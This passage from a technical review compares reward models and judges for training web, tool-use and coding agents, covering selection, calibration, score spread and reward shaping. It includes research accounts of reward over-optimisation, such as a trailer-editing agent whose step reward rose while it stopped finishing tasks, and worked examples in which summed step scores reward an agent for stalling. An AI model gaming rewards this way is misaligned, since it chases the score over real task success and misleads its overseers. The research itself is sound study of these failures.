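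Web-Shepherd had an advantage when scoring GPT-4o-mini's proposals, because GPT-4o-mini had supplied some of the rejected actions in Web-Shepherd's training data. GPT-4o had supplied none, yet Web-Shepherd still helped it complete 13 more tasks, so familiarity with the policy's mistakes can't account for most of Web-Shepherd's usefulness. The live results also partly address the concern that Web-Shepherd had only learned to recognise human demonstrators' actions. No candidate action in a live task comes from a demonstrator, so recognising them can't explain the gain.

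Another possible cause is that the stored states differ from those a live agent reaches. Every stored state lies on a successful route, but a weak live agent spends much of its time on pages it reached by mistake. A reward model that detects a lack of progress on the checklist could be useful there, even if it is mediocre at choosing between two links on the right page. Neither paper tests this. A direct test would save the candidate actions from live runs and have both reward models rank the same sets, once by scoring each action separately and once by comparing actions.

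### Three mistakes and their costs

In Zhang and colleagues' to-do list example, WebArbiter ranked hovering over the link higher than clicking it because hovering would not commit the agent to leaving the page. Such caution makes sense before submitting a form, but opening a to-do list is easy to undo. Hovering used up a step and left the page unchanged, so the agent faced the same choice again. If the reward model keeps ranking the cautious action higher, an agent can stay on one page until it runs out of steps.

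In the GitLab status example, WebArbiter rejected a click on "Edit profile", a less direct route that would probably have worked. The wrong element number is a different kind of mistake. An ordinary program could catch it before any reward model gives a score, by looking up the number on the page and comparing that element's label with the explanation.

Web-Shepherd gave a low score to a useful scroll in a task where the agent had to find a save button. The button was further down the page, but the agent clicked something already in view. The checklist is a more likely cause of the low score than the training data. It contains broad subgoals such as saving a change, and a scroll completes none of them, while a click on a plausible button can look like partial progress. The training data are an unlikely cause because scrolls make up a larger share of the chosen actions than of the rejected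 ones.

The hover and the scroll are both hard to score because the reward model must score an action before its effect is known. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* gives the reward model a prediction of the page that each candidate action would lead to. With these predictions, the model ranked stored actions better than one trained the same way without them. A good prediction would show that hovering changes nothing and that scrolling reveals the button. The score in Dihan and colleagues' tree search follows Web-Shepherd's checklist method and uses only the instruction, the pages seen so far and the actions, so it probably undervalues scrolling in the same way.

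### When no candidate is good

In the GitLab status example, neither candidate was a click on the right element, so the best available choice was the detour. If the detour had not been a candidate, even perfect ranking would have failed.

The selected action can be no better than the best candidate. Suppose the policy includes a workable action among its five candidates 90% of the time. A perfect reward model then selects a workable action with probability 0.9 at each step, and at all ten steps of a task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, unless the agent can repair its mistakes. If the reward model selects the workable action only 80% of the time when there is one, the probability per step falls to 72%.

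The five candidates may also share one misunderstanding. If the policy misinterprets a request for travel time as a request for distance, all five actions may look for the distance. Keeping only the most frequent of 20 proposed actions makes this more likely, since it can drop a rare but correct one. Neither team reports how often a workable action was among the five, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures a better reward model could prevent.

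### When more candidates do harm

More candidates make it more likely that one of them is good, but they also give the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose that 2% of wrong candidates have some feature that earns them a score above every correct one, such as a confident explanation attached to a useless click. The chance that a set of n wrong candidates contains at least one of these is

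1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This is 10% for a set of five and 48% for a set of 32. Selection always picks the action with the highest score, so scoring errors that are rare overall become common among the chosen actions. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which pushing the score higher stops improving the result or makes it worse.

To see both effects together, suppose each candidate independently has a 30% chance of being correct. Of all candidates, 1.4% are then wrong with a spuriously high score (2% of the 70% that are wrong), and 68.6% are wrong with an ordinary score. The agent acts correctly if there is no spurious candidate and at least one correct one, which has probability

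0.986ⁿ − 0.686ⁿ.

| Candidates | Agent acts correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 9 | 85% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 24% |

In this example, task success peaks at nine candidates. With a less reliable reward model, the peak would be lower and would come at fewer candidates. The highest score keeps rising as candidates are added, so the scores alone don't indicate when task success starts to fall.

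Kim and colleagues describe best-of-n selection as a way to look for over-optimisation without running reinforcement learning. But both web experiments used only five candidates, so they don't show how many it would take for success to start falling. Researchers working on SWE-RM, a reward model for software agents, found that verifiers trained on little data can do worse with more candidates.

Repeated judgements help if the spurious scores are random. When Zhang and colleagues had WebArbiter sample 32 judgements instead of one, its accuracy on stored pairs rose, and its best-of-five accuracy rose more. Repetition won't correct a consistent preference for hovering, because most of the judgements will contain the same mistake.

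### Choosing among 32 tool calls

A model can write many versions of a tool call and discard all but one before any is run, so using more candidates is practical. Agarwal and colleagues had various models write 32 answers to each request and used their reward model, ToolRM, to choose one. They compared this with greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by choosing the most probable next word at each step.

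The smallest models gained the most. On five sets of tool-use requests, the 14-billion-parameter ToolRM raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B achieved by greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B gained 6.8 points, and the specialised model xLAM-2-32B gained 2.1. An answer counted as correct only if its calls matched the reference exactly.

On the Berkeley leaderboard, results for single requests and longer conversations diverged. The table shows accuracy in per cent with greedy decoding and then with selection by the same ToolRM:

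| Model writing the calls | Single requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 80.0 | 10.3 → 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 83.0 | 26.4 → 31.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 → 84.2 | 38.3 → 39.6 |
| xLAM-2-1B | 54.8 → 60.9 | 35.1 → 34.3 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.8 → 72.5 | 67.0 → 61.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 75.4 → 77.4 | 65.3 → 63.3 |

Choosing actions by score improved every model on single requests. In conversations, it helped all five Qwen3 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested but made all four xLAM models worse. The conversation results are the closest measure of task success, because the leaderboard grades conversations partly by the state of the system after the calls.

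The overall score for xLAM-2-8B rose from 71.1% to 72.5% even though its accuracy in conversations fell by more than five points. The xLAM models were trained specifically for tool use, so their most probable calls may suit a long conversation better than the calls ToolRM scores highest. Model strength alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the smallest xLAM model lost accuracy while Qwen3-32B, which is larger and did better in conversations, gained.

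The errors that remain after selection also show a bias toward making unnecessary calls. With Qwen3-1.7B, selection reduced the number of errors on single requests from 742 to 573. Wrong parameter values fell from 321 to 231 and badly formed output from 86 to 34. But errors where the model made a call though no available function fitted the request rose from 185 to 210. At least one of the 32 answers to such a request will often contain a well-formed call, which ToolRM then has to rank below a refusal. Only a small share of its training examples showed when not to make a call.

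Agarwal and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on their test pairs, FC-RewardBench, predicts how useful it will be for selecting answers. They tested 11 reward models on calls written by six models, and correlated the reward models' accuracy on the pairs with the accuracy of the answers they selected. The average correlation was 0.84, and the averages for individual call-writing models ranged from 0.62 to 0.94.

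This is better evidence than the web comparison, which had only three reward models, but a correlation of 0.84 from 11 models has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.96. Three of the 11 are versions of ToolRM, which were trained for the purpose and may account for much of the correlation. The test pairs and the tasks also use nearly the same standard, agreement with a reference call. The result supports using FC-RewardBench to choose a reward model for single tool calls, but gives much weaker support for using it to predict success in long conversations, where the same reward model had mixed effects.

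### Choosing among finished pieces of work

Office tasks such as writing a report from several spreadsheets have many acceptable results, and an agent can produce a few versions before delivering one. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate reward for each such task. Language models draft a list of requirements and attach a check to each one, such as recalculating a completion rate from the source rows. The checks are tested on deliberately faulty examples and then stay fixed while the agent works. This reward is not learned from preference pairs, but it lets researchers compare how accurately scores rank the versions with how much choosing by score improves the result.

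The agent produces three candidates: one from the task alone, one revised with feedback from checks, and one guided by a suggested approach. Three language models rank them using the files and the check results. The system delivers the first candidate unless another ranks higher and passes every test the first one passes.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 50 office tasks from WorkBuddy Bench and 104 task versions from Claw-Eval, each scored by the benchmark's own grader on a scale from 0 to 100:

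| | WorkBuddy Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on order | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Score with random choice | 80.4 | 89.1 |
| Score with selection | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Score with the best candidate every time | 87.5 | 95.1 |
| Share of possible gain recovered | 26% | 39% |

On WorkBuddy Bench, always choosing the best candidate would score 7.1 points higher than choosing at random. Choosing by reward model score gained 1.8 of those points.

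Selection recovers less than agreement of about 80% might suggest, partly because agreement is defined as the share of pairs whose order the reward does not reverse. Ties therefore count as agreement, and a reward that gave every candidate the same score would reach 100%. The agreement figure also describes the order given by the share of checks passed, but the three language models made the selection and could rank the candidates differently. Some checks may also have been built after their makers had seen the candidates, which could raise agreement further.

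Agreement also doesn't measure how much each mistake lowers the true score of the chosen candidate. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 90, 60 and 58. If a reward reverses only the last two, it agrees with the true order on two pairs out of three, and the best candidate still ranks first. If it reverses only the first two, agreement is the same, but the top-ranked candidate has a true score of 60, which is worse than the average of about 69 from choosing at random.

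Always delivering the revised candidate did almost as well as selection. It averaged 81.1 and 91.0 on the two benchmarks, and both differences from selection are within the margin of error. The revised candidate was also more consistent, passing all three rounds on 56.0% of the WorkBuddy Bench tasks and 87.5% of the Claw-Eval tasks, compared with 54.0% and 83.7% for selection. On Claw-Eval, it was the best candidate more often than the selected one was, but it lost more points when it failed.

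## Using scores to train the agent

When an agent is trained on a reward model's scores, the size of each score determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages an action, whereas selection depends only on which candidate ranks highest.

GRPO, the algorithm that trained WebArbiter, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, the first two succeed, and two reward models rank all four in the same order:

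| Attempt | Model 1 score | Resulting push | Model 2 score | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (success) | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.69 |
| Second (success) | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −0.24 |
| Third (failure) | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.2 | −0.56 |
| Fourth (failure) | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.1 | −0.88 |

Both models would select the first attempt. But training with Model 2 makes the actions in the second attempt less likely, even though that attempt succeeded.

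As training makes high-scoring actions more frequent, the agent also proposes actions and reaches pages that the reward model's training pairs never covered. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs may then no longer apply.

### Equal in selection, opposite in training

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found two reward models that were almost equally useful for selection but had opposite effects in training. These models score whole coding attempts, and they learn from success labels, not from pairs. Each reads the full record of an attempt and answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent solved the problem. The score is

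P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO)).

The labels come from software tests that a correct fix should pass.

To test selection, Shum and colleagues collected 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Choosing attempts by score raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 percentage points with the first model, verifier A, and by 4.5 with verifier B. They then used each verifier's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

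The models did differ on two other measures. AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct against false acceptances) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

The second measure, expected calibration error, compares scores with success rates. Shum and colleagues sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and computed

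error = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate − average score|.

Suppose 60 of 100 attempts have an average score of 0.9 and 60% of them succeed, while the other 40 average 0.2 and 20% succeed. The gaps between average score and success rate are 0.3 and 0, so the error, weighted by each group's share of attempts, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Verifier A's error was about a third of Verifier B's.

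Both weaknesses can go unnoticed when scores are used to select an attempt, because only the top-ranked attempt has to be good. But during training, the agent learns from every attempt in the group, including mediocre ones.

A perfectly calibrated reward model can still give an agent nothing to learn from. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts and the model scores every attempt 0.6, the calibration error is zero, but the agent learns nothing because the scores are all equal. Shum and colleagues argue that a perfectly calibrated reward would, on average, push the policy in the same direction as true success, but this case is an exception. Some calibration errors are also harmless. If a model scores every attempt 0.2 too high, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the mean score.

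AUC also has a weakness here because it pools attempts at different tasks. A model that only recognised easy tasks would have an AUC above 0.5, but it couldn't rank attempts at the same task, which training with groups requires.

Verifiers A and B also learned from different data, though each had 20,000 examples. A's examples came from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one agent, Claude Sonnet 4, and one collection of tasks, with four failures for every success. B may have failed partly because the attempts of the agent being trained were unlike the examples B had learned from.

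Another experiment varied only the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. The calibration error on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash was 0.080 with two successes per failure and 0.349 with eight failures per success, probably because a model trained mostly on failures scores everything too low. The ratio had little effect on selection, which solved 62.0% of tasks in the first case and 60.2% in the second.

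The amount of data had a similar effect. A model trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Selection improved little after about 25,000 attempts, but calibration and the separation between successes and failures kept improving. A developer who tracked only selection would therefore stop collecting data too soon.

Shum and colleagues used the lessons from these experiments to build their final model, SWE-RM, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent with it. On SWE-bench Verified the agent solved 54.8% of tasks when the reward combined tests with scores, and 51.8% when it used tests alone. The difference is 15 tasks out of 500, which chance could explain. On four other benchmarks the combined reward was also ahead, by 1.5 to 2.5 points (success in per cent):

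| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

These results are from 2025, and current agents do much better, so the gap between the last row and the others is more informative than the rates. According to Shum and colleagues, the poorly calibrated model was comparable to SWE-RM in selection. However, it was trained on only 5,000 attempts and had a lower AUC, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage came from poor calibration.

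A reward model trained only on pairs of actions from the same state gives scores that include an arbitrary constant for each state, so training determines neither their AUC across states nor their calibration. The scores can still serve as rewards when all the actions in a group start from the same state, because subtracting the group's mean score removes the constant. If the algorithm instead compares whole attempts by their step scores, the constants of all the states visited affect the comparison. Even within one state, the gaps between scores depend partly on how long the reward model was trained. High pairwise accuracy or a good result in best-of-n selection is therefore weak evidence that the scores will train an agent well.

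### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Research on chat models had already found that accuracy only loosely predicts training results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the achievable gain in true reward a policy made when it was optimized to score well on the copy.

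The correlation between a copy's accuracy and this gain was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in selection results and 41% in training results. Policies that followed equally accurate reward models had quite different results. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which is a little harsh.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify one thing that accuracy omits, the spread of scores among the outputs a policy is likely to produce. They measure it by the variance,

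V = average of (score − average score)²,

where each output counts in proportion to its probability under the policy.

Suppose an agent on the forum's front page chooses between three actions. Its policy stores one adjustable number for each action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. In basic policy-gradient training, each update changes an action's number in proportion to

probability × (score − average score).

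The table shows this change for two reward models:

| Action | Probability | True chance of success | Model 1 score | Change | Model 2 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the New York forum | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.90 | +0.006 | 0.90 | +0.200 |
| Open the wrong forum | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.89 | +0.001 | 0.10 | −0.196 |
| Log out | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.10 | −0.008 | 0.20 | −0.003 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly ranks logging out above opening the wrong forum, so its accuracy is 67%. Yet the agent's true chance of success initially rises over 70 times as fast with Model 2 as with Model 1. Almost the whole range of Model 1's scores separates the two forums from logging out, which the agent hardly ever does, so opening the right forum scores only slightly higher than opening the wrong one.

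Razin and colleagues prove two general results. The first is that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance under the starting policy. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

The second result is that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with training with some highly inaccurate one. The proof assumes a policy like the one in the table, with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, while the first result covers ordinary language models. Both results assume infinitely small updates and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. Razin and colleagues report that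 their conclusions also held in experiments with standard training methods and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The second theorem establishes only that such reward models exist, not that accurate models usually have little spread. Low spread makes training slow, but accuracy still matters because an inaccurate reward model can send training in the wrong direction. Spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates a weak agent's proposals well may give almost equal scores to a stronger agent's proposals, which are all plausible.

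GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences but also enlarges random errors in the scores by the same factor.

The problem also appeared when Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, trained agents to use software tools. (This is a different group from the one that built Web-Shepherd.) Their reward model estimates whether each step is correct. During training, attempts at the same task received increasingly similar scores. The researchers therefore changed the reward to depend partly on whether a step scored above the average of the earlier steps:

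reward = σ(logit(s) + 5(s − m)).

Here, s is the step's score, m is the average score of the earlier steps, and logit is the inverse of σ. A step scored 0.8 gets 0.92 if the earlier steps averaged 0.6, but only 0.71 if they averaged 0.9. This adjustment raised the agent's success rate from 23.0% to 24.9% on GTA, a set of 229 tool-use tasks, and from 41.5% to 45.0% on ToolBench, a larger collection.

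If the training algorithm adds up the rewards, this formula could let an agent gain slightly by starting badly. Five steps scored 0.8 give a total reward of 4.00, while one step scored 0.5 followed by four scored 0.8 gives 4.06.

### When the agent leaves the training data

During training, the reward model scores only what the current policy produces. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on stored examples can be misleading if those examples differ from the policy's outputs. However, Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on pairs sampled from the policy didn't consistently predict training results any better.

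The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. For best-of-n selection, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of middling and poor responses. For reinforcement learning, it was most predictive on pairs of very good and middling responses. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning improves the policy more aggressively, so the reward model increasingly has to compare good responses with one another. By the same reasoning, a test set full of absurd wrong actions would be a poor guide to the later stages of an agent's training.

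Agents in training also have to act after their own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely include. Kim, In and colleagues studied how earlier mistakes affect reward models that read the agent's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute for each token). They took recorded attempts at tool-use tasks and had GPT-4o-mini replace one earlier step with a plausible mistake, leaving the step to be scored unchanged. The reward models, which were classifiers trained on correct attempts, were much less accurate at scoring steps that followed a mistake.

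In a harder test, some steps continued an earlier mistake and others repaired it. The hidden-state classifiers did no better than chance, and some did worse, because they tended to score steps that continued the mistake above steps that repaired it. Using such a classifier as a reward would discourage the recoveries that let an agent finish a task despite its errors. Reward models trained on pairs from demonstrations could have the same weakness, but this experiment didn't test them.

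PAIR, the resulting reward model, adds a second classifier that also takes as input how the agent distributes its attention over the earlier text. It learns from single steps labeled "correct" or "incorrect", in attempts with and without an inserted mistake. Because it reuses activations the agent has already computed, it adds very little computation.

Agents trained with PAIR succeeded 24.9% of the time on GTA and 45.0% on ToolBench, compared with 18.5% and 38.8% for agents trained only on final outcomes. These are averages of three runs using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024. The standard deviation across runs on GTA was four to six points, so the gain there is uncertain, while the ToolBench gain is firmer. With GPT-4o-mini as the step judge, agents succeeded 23.9% of the time on GTA and 42.0% on ToolBench, so PAIR's advantage over an ordinary judge is small, apart from its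 lower cost.

The other reward models in this experiment show that accuracy on stored steps can predict training results poorly. One hidden-state classifier had an AUC of 0.90 on GTA steps, but the agent trained with it succeeded only 13.7% of the time, less often than the agent trained on outcomes alone. On ToolBench, training with a measure that had an AUC of 0.60 led to 40.3% success, compared with 36.1% for an attention-based classifier with an AUC of 0.78.

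### An agent that kept gathering evidence

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu reported a training run in which the step reward rose while results got worse. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using four types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and finishing the edit with dialogue, music and transitions. Training used 716 tasks from 43 films, and the tests used 81 tasks from six other films.

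A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave every turn a step score. The score was +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task, 0 for routine file operations, and −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something or persistent repetition. The training algorithm added half of the normalised step score to the normalised outcome score, which came from a separate grader.

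Both rewards rose at first, but after the 30th of 50 updates the outcome reward fell while the step reward kept rising. The trained agent averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per task, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls for an agent trained only on outcomes. It kept gathering evidence without delivering a result. A limit on turns, context or output ended 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only agent.

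Zhao and colleagues then repeated the training with a step reward that faded out. It kept its full weight until update 20, shrank to zero by update 30 and stayed there, which left only the outcome reward. The average test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Cutting | Finishing | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
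| Outcome only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Constant step reward | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Fading step reward | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Training with a constant step reward made the agent worse at choosing shots. It scored 0.48 afterward, the same score an editor would get by selecting every available shot.

With the fading reward, only 6.2% of attempts hit a limit. Most of its advantage over outcome-only training was in finishing tasks, the longest type. The untrained agent's attempts at these tasks mixed good and bad turns much more than its attempts at other types, so a single verdict on the whole attempt was less informative about each turn. On the other three types, the two rewards performed about equally well. Each method had one training run, and the test included only 26 finishing tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The difference in the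 share of attempts that hit a limit is too large to be chance.

Longer attempts didn't automatically collect more step reward here, because the algorithm compared each turn's score only with scores at the same turn in other attempts. But this comparison may still have discouraged finishing. Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight attempts find new information and score +1, while the other two save their answers and score 0 because the judge treats saving as a routine file operation. After normalisation and halving, the step reward adds 0.27 to the push on each search and subtracts 0.81 from the push on each saved answer. Zhao and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that inspection and reflection helped early on but later used up the agent's budget when training encouraged them too much.

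### Paying for progress instead of time

Adding up step scores creates a more direct incentive to delay. Suppose a task has five subgoals and each step's score is the share of subgoals completed so far, much like Web-Shepherd's checklist score. One agent finishes in five steps. Another completes four subgoals, waits for ten steps and then finishes. A third completes four and waits until the 20-step limit.

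| Attempt | Sum of scores | Mean score | Sum of changes in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 5 steps | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Waits, then finishes in 15 steps | 11.0 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Never finishes, stops after 20 steps | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |

Both the sum and the mean of the scores favour an agent that waits and never finishes. The mean does so because the waiting agent spends most of its time at a high level of progress. Rewarding the change in score at each step removes this incentive. Waiting then earns nothing, and an agent that undoes a subgoal and completes it again loses 0.2 and then regains it.

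Potential-based shaping is the exact form of this idea. Let Φ(s) be any measure of progress that depends only on the state. Each move from state s to state s′ earns, in addition to the true reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. When the discounted bonuses are added up, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If Φ is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(start), whatever the agent did in between. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best, even if Φ measures progress badly.

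In the table, Φ does not return to zero at the end, so the unfinished attempt keeps a credit of 0.8. This may help if partial work has some value, but an agent that completes the whole checklist in the wrong forum would receive a credit of 1.0. In the strict version, Φ does return to zero, so attempts are ranked only by their true outcome. This version helps only by giving the agent immediate feedback on a useful step, so an algorithm that gives every step in an attempt the same total reward would gain nothing from it.

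Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does not guarantee faster learning. In the tool-use experiments by Kim, In and colleagues, a method called TIPS, which uses this shaping, reached 18.6% success on GTA and 34.8% on ToolBench. Training on outcomes alone reached 18.5% and 38.8%.

### A judge in place of the checking program

Wan and colleagues trained two agents on desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, using their judge, SeekJudge-9B, in place of the benchmark's checking programs. The tasks came from the sections on the Chrome browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The reward for each attempt was a score for the whole attempt plus twice the average of its step scores. Training then encouraged or discouraged every step in the attempt by the same amount.

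OSWorld's checking programs then measured success on separate test tasks. Agents trained with SeekJudge had an average success rate 3.3 percentage points higher (margin of error about 2.3) than agents trained with the checking programs. The difference was larger for UI-TARS-1.5-7B (28.0% versus 22.9%) than for Qwen3-VL-8B (31.6% versus 30.2%). Each part of the benchmark had only 12 to 24 tasks for training and testing.

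Surprisingly, training with SeekJudge's judgments worked better than training with the programs that measured the agents' success. The checking programs produced higher success on the training tasks, but less of that improvement carried over to new ones. SeekJudge grades attempts more finely than pass or fail, which may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because SeekJudge's plain yes-or-no verdicts also led to better results than the checking programs. In a test with UI-TARS on the presentation tasks, success was 30.4% after training with the checking programs, 35.9% with yes-or-no verdicts, 33.6% with graded scores, and 38.8% with graded scores and the step average.

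Giving each step its own reward was less reliable. On the operating-system tasks, it lowered UI-TARS's success by 10.0 points and raised Qwen3-VL's by 10.3. Step judgements were useful as part of a score for the whole attempt, but the experiment gives little support for using them to assign credit step by step.

Wan and colleagues also recorded how often the judge and the checking programs each accepted the same training attempts. Over 75 training steps, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose by 13.7 points according to SeekJudge and by 9.5 according to the programs. With another judge, CUAJudge, the rises were 30.1 and 5.1 points, so most of the apparent improvement was probably not real. The programs may have rejected some valid solutions, which would explain part of the smaller gap for SeekJudge. When a different judge disagreed with rule-based labels on 71 attempts, a person who didn't know which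 verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48.

### Keeping the reward tied to success

Developers can mix true outcomes into the reward, but this isn't always enough. The trailer-editing agent stopped finishing tasks even though its reward included the outcome throughout. The outcome counted for more in SWE-RM's reward. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 plus its score, a finished attempt that failed them earned just its score, and an unfinished attempt earned its score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never earn more than a successful one. The score could only rank attempts with the same result, or place an unfinished attempt above a finished one that failed if its score was more than 0.5 higher.

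This design works only as well as the tests. If they reject a correct fix, a high score can't compensate, which is one reason to prefer a looser mixture of scores and test results when the tests are unreliable.

Fading out the score suits long tasks, where an agent that almost never succeeds learns little from outcomes alone. Step scores can guide it until it succeeds often enough to learn from the outcomes. Choosing when to fade is difficult. Zhao and colleagues picked updates 20 to 30 after watching the run with a constant step reward go wrong, and another task or reward model would probably need a different schedule. Fading also requires an outcome reward to replace the score, so it can't help with tasks whose outcomes nobody can check.

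For those tasks, developers can address the drift away from the original pairs by collecting new pairs from the current agent and retraining the reward model as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent went wrong when its reward model was not updated this way. For a web agent, the new pairs would include pages it reached by mistake and actions it had only recently learned to prefer.

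The new pairs should be added to the old ones rather than replace them. Shum and colleagues compared reward models trained on attempts by the agent they would score, on attempts by another model, and on a mixture of the two. The mixture had the highest AUC for both agents tested, at 0.804 and 0.751. Training on the agent's own attempts alone gave 0.785 and 0.727, which was not clearly better than training on the other model's attempts. They didn't collect new attempts as an agent learned, so this is only indirect evidence about refreshing pairs during training.

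New pairs also need new labels, which are harder to get than before because no demonstrator visited the pages the agent reached by mistake. A person or a strong model has to decide which action is better on those pages.

Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. This keeps the agent's actions closer to those the reward model was trained on, but it also limits how much the agent can improve.

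When checking the outcome of every attempt is too expensive, it is still worth having people check a small sample after every few updates and plotting their verdicts beside the reward model's scores. In the trailer-editing run, the two lines would have separated at about update 30, and the developer could have gone back to the version of the agent from just before then.
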